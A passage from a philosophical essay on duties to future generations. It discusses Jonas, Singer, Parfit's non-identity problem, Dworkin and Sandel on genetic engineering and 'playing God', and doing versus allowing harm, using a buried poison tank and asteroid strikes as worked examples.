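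This leads Jonas to his imperative to act so that the effects of our actions are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He says "genuine" because the survival of human bodies alone would not satisfy him. In the 1972 lecture he worries about drugs and brain implants that would make people easier to manage and less able to answer for themselves.

Jonas thinks Kant's ethics cannot produce this imperative. Kant asks whether everyone could act on a given principle without contradiction, and there is no contradiction in the idea of humanity ending, or in sacrificing later people's existence for present happiness. Jonas also addresses his imperative to public policy rather than private conduct, since hardly any private act could end humanity.

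### From "is" to "ought"

The standard objection comes from David Hume, who pointed out that conclusions about what ought to be do not follow from premises that only describe what is. A biologist could record that an organism keeps itself alive without accepting that its staying alive is good, which seems to be a further claim.

Jonas replies that the objection assumes what it needs to prove. If nature has no value, nobody can find an "ought" in it. But the view that nature has no value is itself a metaphysical assumption, which modern science adopted because it was useful, and other views are possible.

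Tiarsmith thinks this reply fails because the capacity to have purposes makes both good and evil actions possible and gives us no way to distinguish them. This is not quite fair to Jonas, who wants to show that the capacity should continue to exist, not that every use of it is good. People can value eyesight without approving of everything anyone looks at. Tiarsmith can answer that eyesight, like the capacity to have purposes, is valuable only for what people do with it.

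The reply has a more basic weakness. If "living things are good in themselves" is a moral claim, then Jonas is deriving an "ought" from an "ought", which Hume does not object to. But Jonas has then shown only that he may start from such a claim, not that anyone else should.

Jonas uses the example of a newborn to try to support the claim that power creates a duty to use it. *Responsibility to Others in the Future* objects that some people may feel no responsibility when they see a newborn, and that even one such person would mean Jonas's view is not universally valid. This standard is too strict, because murder would not become permissible if one man felt nothing wrong with it. The example seems to deserve more credit. It shows that one person's helplessness and another's ability to help can create a duty without any contract, promise or official position, which is more than Huxley or Simpson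 showed.

It is less clear what Jonas's example of the newborn shows about the far future, because the newborn already exists. A couple who decide not to have children have not neglected a baby. Jonas accepts this, and says that strictly speaking the duty is owed to "the Idea of Man" and not to future individuals. But it is hard to see how an idea could be vulnerable in the way his account requires. Jonas is also committed to much that the example does not support. In the 1972 lecture, he holds that the human series ought to continue even if unhappiness always outweighs happiness in it. Someone who would immediately help an abandoned infant could still doubt that.

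Jonas also argues that only humans can bear responsibility, so if humanity died out, no responsibility would be left in the world. He concludes that responsibility obliges those who have it to make sure that others will have it after them. Tiarsmith argues similarly against the philosopher Jan Narveson, who treats humanity's survival as a matter of preference. According to Tiarsmith, nobody can hold an ethical principle supreme and be indifferent to whether anyone will be left to follow it. This does not follow either. Doctors' duty to treat the sick does not oblige them to make sure that there will always be sick people.

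It is also unresolved whether people are responsible for harms they could prevent but did not cause. On Tiarsmith's reading, Jonas can require people to save the great whales, which human activity endangers, without requiring them to save every species that is losing out to its competitors. But a passer-by who finds a baby on a doorstep did not endanger it. If the power to rescue the baby is enough to create a duty, Jonas needs some other reason why people need not save the failing species. And if people were responsible only for dangers they created, they would have no duty to deflect a comet. The baby case is the better guide, and the limits of the duty probably depend on how much a thing matters and how much people would have to sacrifice to save it.

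### Rescue, vulnerability and capacity

Three other accounts support a duty to help without assuming that nature has purposes. They are easiest to compare using one case. Suppose a chemical company buried a tank of poison outside a town in the 1960s and later went bankrupt. Engineers have now found that the tank will leak in about three hundred years and foul the town's water. Sealing it today would cost £2 million.

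The Australian philosopher Peter Singer wrote *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) while millions of refugees from East Bengal were short of food and shelter. He argues that if people can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do it. Someone who walks past a shallow pond where a child is drowning should wade in, even though it will ruin his clothes. Singer argues that it makes no moral difference if the child is thousands of miles away, or if many other people could help too. He was writing about distance in space, but distance in time seems to matter just as little. His principle implies that the town should seal the tank, and that if it doesn't, the government should, or any stranger who can easily afford to.

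Singer needs only one premise about value, that suffering and death are bad. His principle clearly applies to letting harm happen, and it limits how much people must sacrifice to prevent it. It also doesn't require the surgeon to kill one person to save his five patients, because Singer holds that nobody has to do something wrong in itself. But it gives the same duty to everyone who can help within these limits, so it doesn't settle who should act first.

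Nearly everyone accepts that we have duties to children, friends and patients. In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), Robert Goodin argues that we have these duties because those people are especially vulnerable to our choices. He thinks this is a better explanation than the one people often give, which is that we took the duties on voluntarily. On his account, the more someone's interests depend on what a particular person does, the stronger that person's duty to protect them. He extends this argument to foreigners, future generations and animals.

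On Goodin's view, the present council's responsibility for the tank depends partly on what later councils will be able to do. The townspeople of three centuries from now are vulnerable to the present council and to every council in between. If sealing the tank will be just as easy in 2150, the present council can share the task with its successors. But if the records are likely to get lost, or the tank will soon be too corroded to touch, the future town depends almost entirely on people alive now.

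Vulnerability alone cannot create a duty, though. A grocer may be ruined if someone opens a better shop across the road, and a man may be miserable if the woman he loves turns him down. Both are highly vulnerable to another person's choice, but neither has a claim on it. Goodin's account therefore depends on a prior view about which interests people are entitled to have protected, and any plausible view would include safe drinking water.

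Singer leaves open who should put a bad situation right when several agents could. The political philosopher David Miller takes up this question in *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001). The task might fall to whoever caused the situation, whoever is to blame for it, or those who share a community with the victims. The *capacity principle* assigns it to whoever is best able to carry it out, so if a bather is in trouble, the strongest swimmer on the beach should go in.

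Miller sees two problems with the capacity principle. The person who can help most effectively may not be the one who can do so with the least hardship, since the strongest swimmer may be terrified of the waves. The principle also ignores how the situation came about. If a bather keeps swimming out past the warning flags, or a friend pushed him in, that seems relevant to who should rescue him. Miller concludes that no single principle is adequate. Each is based on a real connection between an agent and a person in need, and we have to judge in each case which connections are strongest.

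When a harm lies far in the future, there are unusually few candidates for the duty to prevent it. The company that buried the tank no longer exists, its directors are dead, and the people who will drink the water cannot go back in time to seal the tank. If the opportunity to act will not last, the living are like someone alone on the beach, and being able to help may be enough to make them responsible. But all of Miller's difficulties return when we ask who among the living should act. The town has the closest ties to the future victims, the government has more money, and neither did anything to cause the problem.

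### Whether greater ability brings greater duties

If ability helps determine who has a duty, people with more ability might have more duties. People with less mental capacity ordinarily have less responsibility. Children and people with dementia are less responsible than healthy adults, and patients who recover become more responsible again. In *Enhancing Responsibility* (2013), Nicole Vincent asks whether people who raise their mental capacity above the normal range, by drugs or other means, also become more responsible.

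In *How Cognitive Enhancement Can Change Our Duties* (2014), Filippo Santoni de Sio, Nadira Faulmüller and Vincent argue that if a safe, reliable and effective enhancement drug existed, people in jobs such as surgery and flying might in some circumstances have a duty to take it. Suppose a surgeon at the end of a long shift is about to begin a six-hour operation, and a pill would steady her concentration and do her no more harm than a cup of coffee. If she refuses it and the patient dies because her attention wandered, his family could fairly ask why she did not take it.

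The conditions about safety and effectiveness are hard to meet. In a trial published by Colin Sugden and colleagues in 2012, the stimulant modafinil helped sleep-deprived doctors on some tests of memory and attention but not on tests of clinical motor skill. Surgeons also have a strong claim to decide what goes into their own bodies, and a hospital with exhausted staff could change the rota instead.

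Even if a surgeon could take a perfect pill to sharpen her mind, her duty to her patient would come from having agreed to operate on him. She already had to be careful, and the pill would change what being careful involves. A retired surgeon who took the same pill at home would not owe anyone an operation. Greater ability makes existing duties more exacting, but it creates new ones mainly when someone is in danger and nobody else is as well placed to help. If every new ability brought new duties, people who wanted fewer duties would have a good reason not to learn useful skills such as swimming.

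Better forecasts make humanity's existing duties more demanding, as they did the dam keeper's. Miller's complaint about history also applies here. A poor country does not take over the duties of the countries that emitted most of the carbon just because it acquires a good climate model.

There may also be a duty to improve our foresight. Jonas holds that knowledge becomes "a prime duty" once actions reach so far, and that it ought to match the scale of what people can do. He concedes that it cannot, because the power to act grows faster than the power to predict. He concludes that ignorance is itself a reason for restraint, an idea he later developed into a rule of giving priority to forecasts of bad outcomes.

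### To whom the duty is owed

Most duties are owed to someone who can complain if we neglect them, but we can also have a duty not to injure whoever comes along. Groves, in *Future ethics*, discusses a person who leaves broken glass in the undergrowth, where it later injures a child. Leaving it there was wrong even if the child had not been born at the time. So the fact that the people the tank would poison do not exist yet is not by itself much of an obstacle to our having a duty to them.

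In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit described a deeper difficulty, which he called the *non-identity problem*. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if a woman's parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child.

Suppose that sealing the tank means closing the main road for a year and bringing in two hundred workers, and that the council would otherwise spend the money on a railway station. Either choice affects who meets whom and when couples conceive, and these differences spread through the population. After three centuries, nobody living in the town would have existed if the council had chosen differently. The council builds the station. In 2326 a woman called Clara drinks the water, falls ill and dies at forty, after a life that was well worth living. If the council had sealed the tank, Clara would never have been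 born. The council has therefore not made her, or anyone else it poisoned, worse off. Its choice looks plainly wrong, but it is hard to find anyone who is worse off because of it.

One response is that Clara has a right not to be poisoned, which the council violated even if she is glad to be alive. Joel Feinberg held that future people have such rights if they come into existence, but no right to come into existence. This may explain how the council wronged Clara, but it leads to trouble in more extreme cases, as Tiarsmith observes about theories of justice between generations, including John Rawls's. If our only duties are to the people who will in fact exist, we violate those duties by leaving a depleted world, but we could escape them by depleting it so thoroughly that nobody is born.

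Parfit himself argued that a choice can be wrong even if it harms no particular person. When the same number of people will live whatever we do, the outcome is worse if they have a lower quality of life than the people who would have lived instead. On this view, the council did wrong because the town could have had healthy people in it, whoever they were. This principle does not apply when our choice affects how many people will live. Parfit could not find a satisfactory principle for those choices, the most extreme of which is whether humanity goes extinct.

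Tiarsmith points out that Jonas avoids the problem because he ascribes no rights or interests to particular future people. The drawback is that Jonas has to rely on the Idea of Man instead.

In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that philosophers have focused too much on benefiting future people and neglected how much the living depend on the existence of future generations. He had earlier asked readers to imagine that they would live out their normal lives, but that the earth would be destroyed thirty days after their death. He also used the scenario of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile, so no one is born to replace those who die, though no one dies early. Scheffler conjectures that in such a world many activities would come to seem pointless, including cancer research and perhaps even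 writing novels or playing music.

If Scheffler is right, people have several reasons to want humanity to survive and flourish. Their own lives would be emptier otherwise. Many of them love humanity and would grieve at its end. They also value particular things, such as a language or a science, and valuing something partly means wanting it to last. Scheffler finds a kind of reciprocity here, because future people depend on us for their existence and we depend on the prospect of their existence for much of the value in what we do. Groves makes a similar point about care, arguing that a scientist who became convinced that scientific knowledge would largely vanish would feel diminished now.

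None of these reasons depends on who the future people are, so the non-identity problem does not apply to them. For example, someone who wants the town to have a good choir in 2326 does not mind whether Clara or somebody else sings in it.

The argument's weak point is that reasons to care about the future do not by themselves create duties. Scheffler does not claim that they do. His main subject is why future generations matter to us, which he considers a broader question than what we owe them. A duty is supposed to apply even to people who don't care. A recluse who values nothing that will outlast him has few of Scheffler's reasons, but he still has a duty not to poison the reservoir. The reasons may also weaken with distance. In the film *Annie Hall*, a boy stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding, and the scene is funny because the end of the universe seems too distant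 to matter to his homework.

Writers on this subject often treat two duties as one. The duty not to ruin the lives of future people is fairly secure. It resembles ordinary duties such as not poisoning people, and either Clara's rights or Parfit's comparison would explain it. The duty to ensure that there are future people is more controversial. Jonas's arguments for it are weak, but Scheffler gives the living good reasons to act as if they had it.

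### How much the duty can ask

Singer accepted that his principle would transform the lives of people in rich countries. In its strong form, they would have to keep giving until giving more would cause them about as much suffering as it relieved. Including future people makes the principle far more demanding. If humanity survives, the people still to come may vastly outnumber those now alive. On a simple count, nearly any present sacrifice would then be worth making for a tiny improvement in their prospects, and parents might have to give up their children's schooling.

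Chernilo raises a related objection to Jonas. If we may not sacrifice future people, how much may we ask of people alive today, especially those who do not yet have a decent life and might have to use up natural resources to get one? The question is practical because Jonas doubted that democracies could restrain themselves. He was willing to accept rule by well-meaning technocrats as a lesser evil, and he was impressed by central planning in the socialist countries of his day, which Chernilo considers a mistake. But a duty to protect later generations does not give anyone the authority to impose it on others.

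People can have a duty even if it is burdensome. Countries at war ask for enormous sacrifices, sometimes rightly. The burden is a strong objection to a duty to make the future as good as possible, since there would always be more to do, but a much weaker objection to a duty to keep the future from going terribly. Jonas's imperative is of this more modest kind. He mostly forbids things, and a society could obey him in many ways while still spending money on schools and choirs. Some of his prohibitions would be expensive, such as a ban on extracting oil, but they would not take over everyone's life.

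The burden on each person also depends on how many share it. Liam Murphy, in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), argues that nobody has to do more than they would if everyone did their fair share. If the town has 40,000 taxpayers, sealing the tank costs each of them £50. Murphy's limit is too lenient in some emergencies. If two adults come across two drowning children and one adult walks away, the other should rescue both. The limit is more plausible when the task is large and the extra burden would be heavy.

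So the bridge principle is false as it stands, but a narrower one is defensible. People who can foresee and control a morally important outcome have a duty to keep it from being terrible if they can do so without unreasonable sacrifice and without wronging anyone. They must also have some connection to the matter that others lack, or there must be nobody better placed to act. This principle still covers what people merely let happen, and it allows the duty to vary greatly from person to person. The council knows about the tank and can raise the money, so it ought to have the tank sealed. A pensioner in the same town who has never heard of the tank may owe the people of 2326 nothing beyond her £50.

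## What changes when an outcome passes from chance to choice

In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that posed no threat to Earth, and changed its orbit. Nobody had moved an asteroid before. Until then, whether an asteroid hit Earth was a matter of chance, but for some asteroids it may now depend on what people decide. If the narrower bridge principle is right, an asteroid strike on a city that would have been a misfortune when nobody could prevent it could be a scandal once people can. The harm would be the same in both cases, so it is not obvious what the difference amounts to.

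### Dworkin on playing God

In *Playing God* (1999), an essay for Prospect magazine, the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin tries to explain why people find human cloning and genetic engineering so repellent. He thinks the revulsion is too strong to be explained by the usual objections, which are that these techniques are dangerous, that only the rich could afford them and that they would make people too alike. He suggests that people divide the world into what they are responsible for and what they are powerless to change. The Greeks assigned the second part to fate, religious people assign it to God, and others to nature. Dworkin calls this boundary between chance and choice "the spine of our morality", and thinks any serious shift in it is bound to disorient us.

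He gives pride, blame and compensation as examples of attitudes that depend on where the boundary between chance and choice lies. People take pride in good looks they were born with, though they did nothing to earn them, but a woman who owes the same looks to a surgeon can only be pleased with the result. Shakespeare's Richard III can curse fate for his crooked back, but he has nobody to blame for it. People feel more responsibility to compensate victims of industrial accidents than to compensate people born with genetic defects or struck by lightning, which insurers call an "act of God". If parents and their geneticists chose our genes, we would have to rethink all three attitudes.

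Dworkin points out that new technology has changed people's moral views before. When doctors became able to keep dying patients alive long after their lives had any meaning for them, many people changed their minds about euthanasia. He concludes that people who dread genetic engineering are mostly afraid "of losing our grip on what is wrong". That explains their revulsion but doesn't justify it. If our values depend on a mistaken belief that our genes are beyond our control, the responsible course is to revise those values, and turning back would be "irresponsible cowardice".

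Dworkin is right that the values need revising, but he concludes too quickly that we should use the new power. People can accept that something is now within their control and decide, without cowardice, to leave it alone. Chemists know how to make nerve gas, for example, and nearly every government has agreed not to have any.

His boundary separates what people are responsible for from what they cannot change, so it also leaves out the many things they can change but have no duty to. For example, a man could learn Welsh or shave off his beard. When an outcome comes within people's power, they lose the excuse that nothing could be done, but whether they then have a duty depends on the other conditions in the narrower bridge principle.

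In the example of compensation, a worker whose leg is crushed in a machine may have a negligent employer who ought to pay, but it doesn't follow that the community owes any less to a walker who loses a leg to lightning. Dworkin's own theory of equality suggests that it owes the walker no less. He distinguishes *option luck*, which is how a person's deliberate gambles turn out, from *brute luck*, which is everything else that happens to them. *Does luck egalitarianism lose its appeal in the face of genetic engineering?* (Theophilopoulou, 2015) explains that Dworkin is a luck egalitarian, meaning that he considers inequalities due to brute luck unfair. Lightning and bad genes are both brute luck, so the feeling that we owe less to victims of acts of God may be one of the convictions that need revising.

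### Genes and justice

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examines the phrase "playing God" in *What Sort of People Should There Be?* (1984). He imagines that genetic engineers could raise the average IQ by fifteen points. People who object to this would not want to lower the average if it had always been fifteen points higher. They therefore object only to someone choosing the outcome, not to the outcome itself.

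Glover finds it hard to say what is wrong with deciding our genetic future, unless there is a God whose plan we would disrupt. A ban on interfering with natural selection would rule out medicine. A ban on altering genes directly would rule out removing the gene for Huntington's disease from an embryo, which he thinks hardly anyone should oppose. People already change the gene pool. Britain's National Health Service keeps alive some people with inherited disorders who would otherwise have died before having children, and few people object. Controversy starts when someone aims at a genetic change. But if Sidgwick was right that we are as responsible for the effects we foresee as for those we want, part of our genetic future was a matter of choice long before gene editing.

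Glover reduces the objection to a protest against a few fallible people making such an important decision. Scientists might care too much about intelligence, and he doubts that a committee of businessmen, trade unionists and a clergyman would do much better. Their mistakes might also be hard to undo. If they tried to produce unusually creative people who turned out to be violent as well, those people might like being that way and refuse to have their children corrected. Glover concludes that we should alter genes only when the risk of disaster is very small and the benefit is large enough to justify it. He calls this a principle of caution and prefers it to a ban, because leaving genes alone might carry greater risks.

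*From Chance to Choice* (2000), by the philosophers Allen Buchanan, Dan Brock, Norman Daniels and Daniel Wikler, treats the shift as a question of justice. Caruana (2005) notes in a review of the book that people traditionally thought someone born with poor intellectual potential was unlucky but not a victim of injustice. The book argues that this view no longer holds once medicine can intervene, and that justice requires genetic treatment when it could prevent a disease from seriously limiting someone's opportunities.

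Buchanan and his co-authors do not think justice requires every possible improvement. Extra height gives nobody an advantage if everyone gets it, and is unfair if only the rich get it. They also hold that children have a right to an open future, so parents may not close off opportunities to impose their own idea of a good life. In *Genes, Justice, and Human Nature* (2000), the book's third chapter, they ask whether the right to health care covers enhancement as well as treatment, and whether researchers should work on whatever the market will pay for, such as a cure for baldness.

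Their argument about disease is probably the best example of new power turning a misfortune into an injustice. But it relies on a duty that existed before gene therapy, the duty to secure equality of opportunity. Gene therapy gives a society a new way to fulfil that duty, much as a working telephone would give the engineer a way to warn the dam keeper.

Theophilopoulou also reconstructs a problem that the book raises for luck egalitarians. Genetic inequalities are brute luck, and genetic engineering turns brute luck into option luck. So luck egalitarians seem committed to supporting every kind of genetic engineering until everyone's genes are equally good. Some critics add that anyone who refused the engineering would lose their claim to help, because their disadvantages would now be their own choice.

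Theophilopoulou replies with Dworkin's remark that genes designed by other people are still luck for the person who has them. An embryo hasn't gambled on anything, and people in the far future will likewise have had no part in nearly all the decisions that the living make about it. In the example of the buried tank, Clara has no more say over the poison in her water than she would over arsenic seeping from natural rock. The poison is therefore brute luck for her, even though it resulted from the council's choice and she can blame the council for it.

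### The explosion of responsibility

In *The Case Against Perfection* (2004), the political philosopher Michael Sandel accepts that greater power brings greater responsibility, and regards this as a reason not to want the power. He argues that the trouble with genetic enhancement is "the explosion, not the erosion, of responsibility". A basketball coach can already blame a player for standing in the wrong place, and could also blame him for being too short if players could choose their height. Parents would have to answer both for choosing the wrong traits for their children and for failing to choose the right ones. Sandel already finds signs of this in professional sport, where players on some teams face criticism for "playing naked" if they take the field without stimulants.

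These examples seem to assume the broad bridge principle, that whoever can change something must answer for not changing it. That principle is false, since parents who decline to make a healthy daughter three inches taller have not neglected her. But Sandel is also predicting what people will come to expect of one another, and the story about stimulants suggests that expectations can grow even when duties don't, so a coach may still shout at a player for not doing something the player had no duty to do.

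Sandel thinks people would lose humility and solidarity too. Parents learn humility from loving children whose qualities they did not choose, an attitude he calls, borrowing a theologian's phrase, "openness to the unbidden". Successful people have a reason to share their wealth if they recognise that their talents are good fortune. Similarly, healthy people who buy insurance help to pay for the sick because nobody knows in advance who will fall ill. If genetic tests could predict everyone's health, the people with good prospects would leave the scheme and premiums would rise sharply for everyone else.

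Dworkin discusses nearly the same problem in *Playing God* but concludes that the state should provide tax-funded basic health insurance. A government can make healthy people contribute even if they know they will stay healthy. People also show solidarity with those who bear much of the responsibility for their own trouble, as when mountain rescue teams go out for climbers who ignored the weather forecast.

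In *Mastery Without Mystery* (2011), the Oxford philosopher Guy Kahane attacks Sandel's idea of the unbidden. He points out that the sunrise and the fact that two and two make four are also unbidden, because nobody controls either. He thinks that if something matters to us and we may permissibly bring it about, we have good reason to do so, because the result is more likely to be good than if we leave it to chance. Believers in providence might disagree. The Moravian Church once drew lots to decide whether couples should marry, because it thought the lots expressed God's will. But for anyone who believes that nobody is guiding events, leaving something to chance suggests that it doesn't matter much.

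Kahane also argues that keeping genes beyond human control would itself be an exercise of control, because people who want to ban enhancement are trying to master technology and the future. He suspects them of clinging to a familiar kind of unpredictability. If unpredictability in having children were so valuable, we could require everyone to use contraception that fails at random.

The argument about control proves less than Kahane suggests. A warden can fence off a meadow and let whatever blows in grow there. He controls only the fence, and valuing a meadow that nobody planned is not self-defeating. But he is still responsible for putting up the fence, so if the meadow fills with a weed that poisons the neighbour's cattle, he cannot say that he had nothing to do with it.

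Kahane's presumption in favour of control also depends on people knowing what they are doing. A child with a screwdriver has more control over the inside of a watch than a child without one, but is also more likely to damage it. Glover's worry about irreversible mistakes applies whenever people have much more power than foresight.

*Human Enhancement and the Giftedness of Life* (Hauskeller, 2011) defends Sandel by attributing a more modest claim to him. The bioethicist Leon Kass had objected that nature's gifts include smallpox and malaria. Hauskeller replies that these are given but are not gifts, because a gift has to be good. The person who receives it must also have had no right to it. A gift does not need a giver, since people are often grateful for their health, or for having fallen in love, without being grateful to anyone. Someone who thinks that all the good things in his life are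 his own doing has no reason for this sort of gratitude, and Hauskeller thinks such a person will be less inclined to help others.

Frances Kamm, another critic of Sandel, had argued that a desire for mastery may reflect badly on people without making their actions wrong. Hauskeller answers that Sandel is calling enhancement unwise, not immoral. People who are always looking for something better may stop enjoying what they have, until they hear "all Mozart as potential Muzak". Buchanan had replied to Sandel that plenty would always remain beyond our control, so there would be no shortage of gifts, but Hauskeller's concern is whether people would still appreciate them.

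This makes Sandel's argument more persuasive about happiness but less relevant to duty. Losing gratitude matters, and it might be a good reason not to design a musical child. But it is no reason to let an asteroid hit a city, because by Hauskeller's own distinction the asteroid is merely given rather than a gift.

### Whether declining to steer is a choice

People often say that not choosing is also a choice, and this is partly true. If not choosing counts as a choice, humanity is choosing its future whatever it does, which would support Huxley's remark about a post that man cannot refuse.

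People who have never considered whether to look ahead have not chosen to remain ignorant. A careless dam keeper who never thinks of the gauge has not chosen to leave it unread. He may be to blame for the omission, but that takes a separate argument. Once someone points out the gauge, he has to choose whether to read it. If he walks past, he has decided not to look, and it is fair to ask him why.

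A person who deliberately leaves something uncontrolled has not chosen what happens next. If a mother tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets the window seat, she chooses the coin toss but does not choose Anna over Ben. She has to justify using a coin, which is easy because either result would be fine. If she tossed a coin to decide whether to give Ben his insulin, she could not defend herself by saying she had left the result to chance.

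"Declining to steer" can mean either letting something happen or doing it without thinking about where it leads. Many philosophers believe that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Jonathan Bennett proposed a precise test for telling them apart. A person makes something happen if most of the ways she could have moved at the time would not have led to it, and lets it happen if nearly all of them would have. Nearly anything else the dam keeper might have done would have left the gate shut, so by opening it he made the flood happen. If the engineer had a working telephone and didn't call, she let the flood happen, because the village would still have flooded if she had made tea, gone home or done almost anything else. Bennett himself thought this difference had no moral importance.

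The British philosopher Philippa Foot described two cases that suggest otherwise. In the first, rescuers in a jeep are hurrying to save five people from the rising tide when they hear of one person in danger somewhere else. They cannot reach everyone, so they leave the one to drown and save the five. In the second, the one person is trapped on the narrow road to the beach, and the rescuers can reach the five only by driving over him. One person dies and five live in both cases, but most people think the rescuers may leave someone to drown to save the five and may not run someone over to do so. Foot explains this difference by arguing that a person's right not to be killed is stronger than his right to be helped.

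James Rachels argued in 1975 that the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter in itself. He compared two men who each stand to inherit money if a young cousin dies. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones goes into the bathroom intending to do the same, but his cousin slips, hits his head and drowns while Jones watches. Jones seems just as bad as Smith. This shows that some omissions are as bad as killing. It doesn't follow that a person who fails to give £3,000 to a charity that would have saved a child is as bad as Smith, because Jones wanted his cousin dead and could easily have saved him.

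Failing to prevent an avoidable harm is not automatically as bad as causing it. A person can completely fulfil the duty not to kill strangers by doing nothing. A duty to prevent every death one could prevent would be as demanding as the strong form of Singer's principle, and most of the people it applied to could reasonably expect someone else to act. These differences largely disappear when helping requires little sacrifice and only one person can do it.

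Much of what people call drifting into the future is action rather than omission. A driver who takes his hands off the wheel but keeps his foot on the accelerator causes the crash. Power companies that burn coal without considering the next century are likewise doing harm. The rule against doing harm is stricter than the rule against allowing it, so they need a better excuse than someone who fails to deflect an asteroid.

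### When to leave a matter to chance

People sometimes have good reason to leave a decision to chance. If two patients need the only dialysis machine and neither has a stronger claim, a doctor can toss a coin. Each patient then has an equal chance, regardless of which one the doctor likes.

In *Life, chance & life chances* (2008), the historian of science Lorraine Daston observes that a lottery of this kind makes people's chances equal without making their lives equal, and that holding one is pointless unless some lots are better than others. She thinks the idea that justice concerns equal chances in life is fairly recent. Most societies supposed that lives followed fate or providence. People had to get used to statistics, and to the moral equality of all persons, before they could regard unequal chances at birth as a scandal. *Luck, Genes, and Equality* (2009) considers a lottery as one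 of several ways to allocate genetic advantages.

A lottery's fairness doesn't excuse terrible outcomes. Daston recalls Jorge Luis Borges's story about a Babylon where a lottery makes every man a proconsul at one time and a slave at another, which is perfectly fair and also a nightmare. Similarly, a doctor who flips a fair coin to decide which patient gets a dialysis machine is still at fault if there is a second machine in the storeroom. Leaving an asteroid to chance is even less like a fair lottery, because nobody has given the people underneath it an equal chance and there is no scarce good to share out.

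Daston would still keep some chance in life because people learn from it. A move, a love affair or the birth of a child can upset people's plans and give them experiences they would never have thought to arrange. She asks which risks are "lots no one should have to draw" and which are worth bearing. Human extinction is clearly a risk no one should have to bear, but people can safely leave musical tastes in 2326 to chance.

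The other good reason for restraint is respect for other people's choices. Kahane remarks that we often have reason to limit our control so that others can run their own lives, even if they will do it badly. If the living don't try to settle what language or form of government their descendants will have, they are leaving the matter to their descendants rather than to chance.

Many free choices can add up to an outcome that nobody chose. Robert Nozick proposed a "genetic supermarket" where parents would order their children's traits and no central authority would decide what humans should be like. Glover replies that many parents might order competitive, selfish children, expecting them to do well. Other parents would then feel forced to do the same, creating a society that most of them disliked. He prefers a mixed system, in which parents choose within limits that voters set. Similarly,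 people can leave their descendants free to choose only if they ensure that those descendants exist and still have options.

### One catastrophe with three causes

The effects of the shift from chance to choice are easiest to separate if the outcome stays the same, such as ten million people on a coast dying in a single day.

In each of three hypothetical cases, the same ten million people die within a few hours. In the first, an asteroid kills them, and no instrument anyone could have built would have detected it. In the second, astronomers spot the asteroid ten years ahead and put the chance of an impact at 1%. A mission to deflect it would cost £5 billion and have an 80% chance of working. Several governments could afford the mission, but they argue about who should pay until it is too late, and the asteroid hits. In the third, two governments go to war over a border, and their weapons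 kill the ten million people.

Deaths are probably not much worse when humans cause them. Suppose someone far away can prevent either an asteroid strike that will kill ten million people or a war that will kill nine million others. If deaths were much worse when humans caused them, she ought to stop the war. But it is hard to see how she could justify this to the extra million people she would leave to die because an asteroid, rather than an army, was going to kill them. Wars do tend to leave behind hatred and further wars, which are reasons to think a real war worse, but an asteroid strike that had those effects would be worse too. Some philosophers hold that wrongdoing makes the world worse in itself. Perhaps it does, but probably not by as much as a million deaths.

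Nobody is to blame for the undetectable asteroid. For the one that astronomers detected, the obvious candidates for blame are the governments that knew about it and could have paid for a mission to stop it. If each of them honestly expected another to pay, they are less to blame than leaders who start a war for territory. If one of them blocked the mission because it wanted a rival people gone from the coast, it is like Jones at the bath, and about as much to blame as the leaders who went to war. Starting the war is usually worse than failing to stop the asteroid, but how much worse depends on why people acted or failed to act.

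The two versions also differ in the reasons people had beforehand. In the first, nobody had a reason to do anything about that particular asteroid, although they may have had a reason to store food in case of a disaster. In the second, the mission would have saved 80,000 lives in expectation (10 million × 0.01 × 0.8), at a cost of £62,500 each. If the astronomers had been certain of the impact, the cost would have been £625 each. This calculation doesn't depend on who would be to blame for a strike. A neutral country would have had an equally good reason to pay for peace talks if the same sum had the same chance of saving the same number of people from a war.

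The two governments that went to war had a further reason not to, because they would be doing the killing. That reason does not depend only on the number of deaths. Most people would say a general may not start a war that kills nine million people, even if he needs the territory to launch a spacecraft that will save ten million.

When a catastrophe passes from chance to choice, people gain a reason to prevent it, because they can now do something about it, and they may be to blame if they ignore that reason. The catastrophe itself is no worse than before, so someone who cares about preventing deaths should be as willing to pay for a defence against asteroids as for an equally effective defence against war.

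### Whether people's reactions are a guide

Psychologists have found that many people do not reason in this way. Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron (1990) asked people to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 out of every 10,000 children. A vaccine would give complete protection against the flu but would kill some of the children who had it. The participants stated the highest death rate from the vaccine at which they would still vaccinate their own child. Someone who only wanted the child to live should have accepted any figure below 10. Most people gave a figure well below 9, and their average was about 5. Ritov and Baron found the same reluctance when they asked people to decide as policymakers for large numbers of children. Some participants explained that they would be responsible for a death from the vaccine but not, or not as much, for a death from flu.

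Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb argued in 2003 that studies like this one had not convincingly shown a general reluctance to vaccinate. But the common explanation that some participants gave is a bad one in this case. A parent who refuses a vaccine that kills 6 in 10,000 exposes the child to a risk of 10 in 10,000. The distinction between doing and allowing is most plausible when it protects one person from being sacrificed for others, like the man trapped on the road to the beach. Here the same child faces both risks, so nobody is sacrificed, and the parent makes the child less safe in order to feel less responsible.

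A policymaker's position is slightly different, because the vaccine will kill some children who would have survived the flu. But no one can tell in advance which ones, and vaccination lowers the risk for every child. In a country with a million children, refusing the same vaccine would mean 1,000 deaths instead of 600. An official would need a very good reason to accept the extra 400 deaths, and not wanting to cause any deaths himself isn't a good enough reason.

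Across four experiments, Michael Siegrist and Bernadette Sütterlin (2014) found that people judged the same bad outcome, such as the number of birds killed by an oil spill, more harshly when humans had caused it than when nature had. People also judged nuclear power more negatively than solar power when given identical information about the risks. Siegrist and Sütterlin attribute this to the feelings each hazard arouses and regard it as a bias that can lead to riskier decisions.

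If people judge birds' deaths from oil to be worse when someone spilled it than when it seeped naturally from the seabed, whether they are biased depends on which question they thought they were answering. If they were judging how bad the deaths were, they made a mistake, because the oil harms the birds just as much either way. If they were partly expressing anger at whoever spilled the oil, the anger may have been quite reasonable. People tend to mix these judgements, just as they rate someone as more of a cause when they think that person is more to blame.

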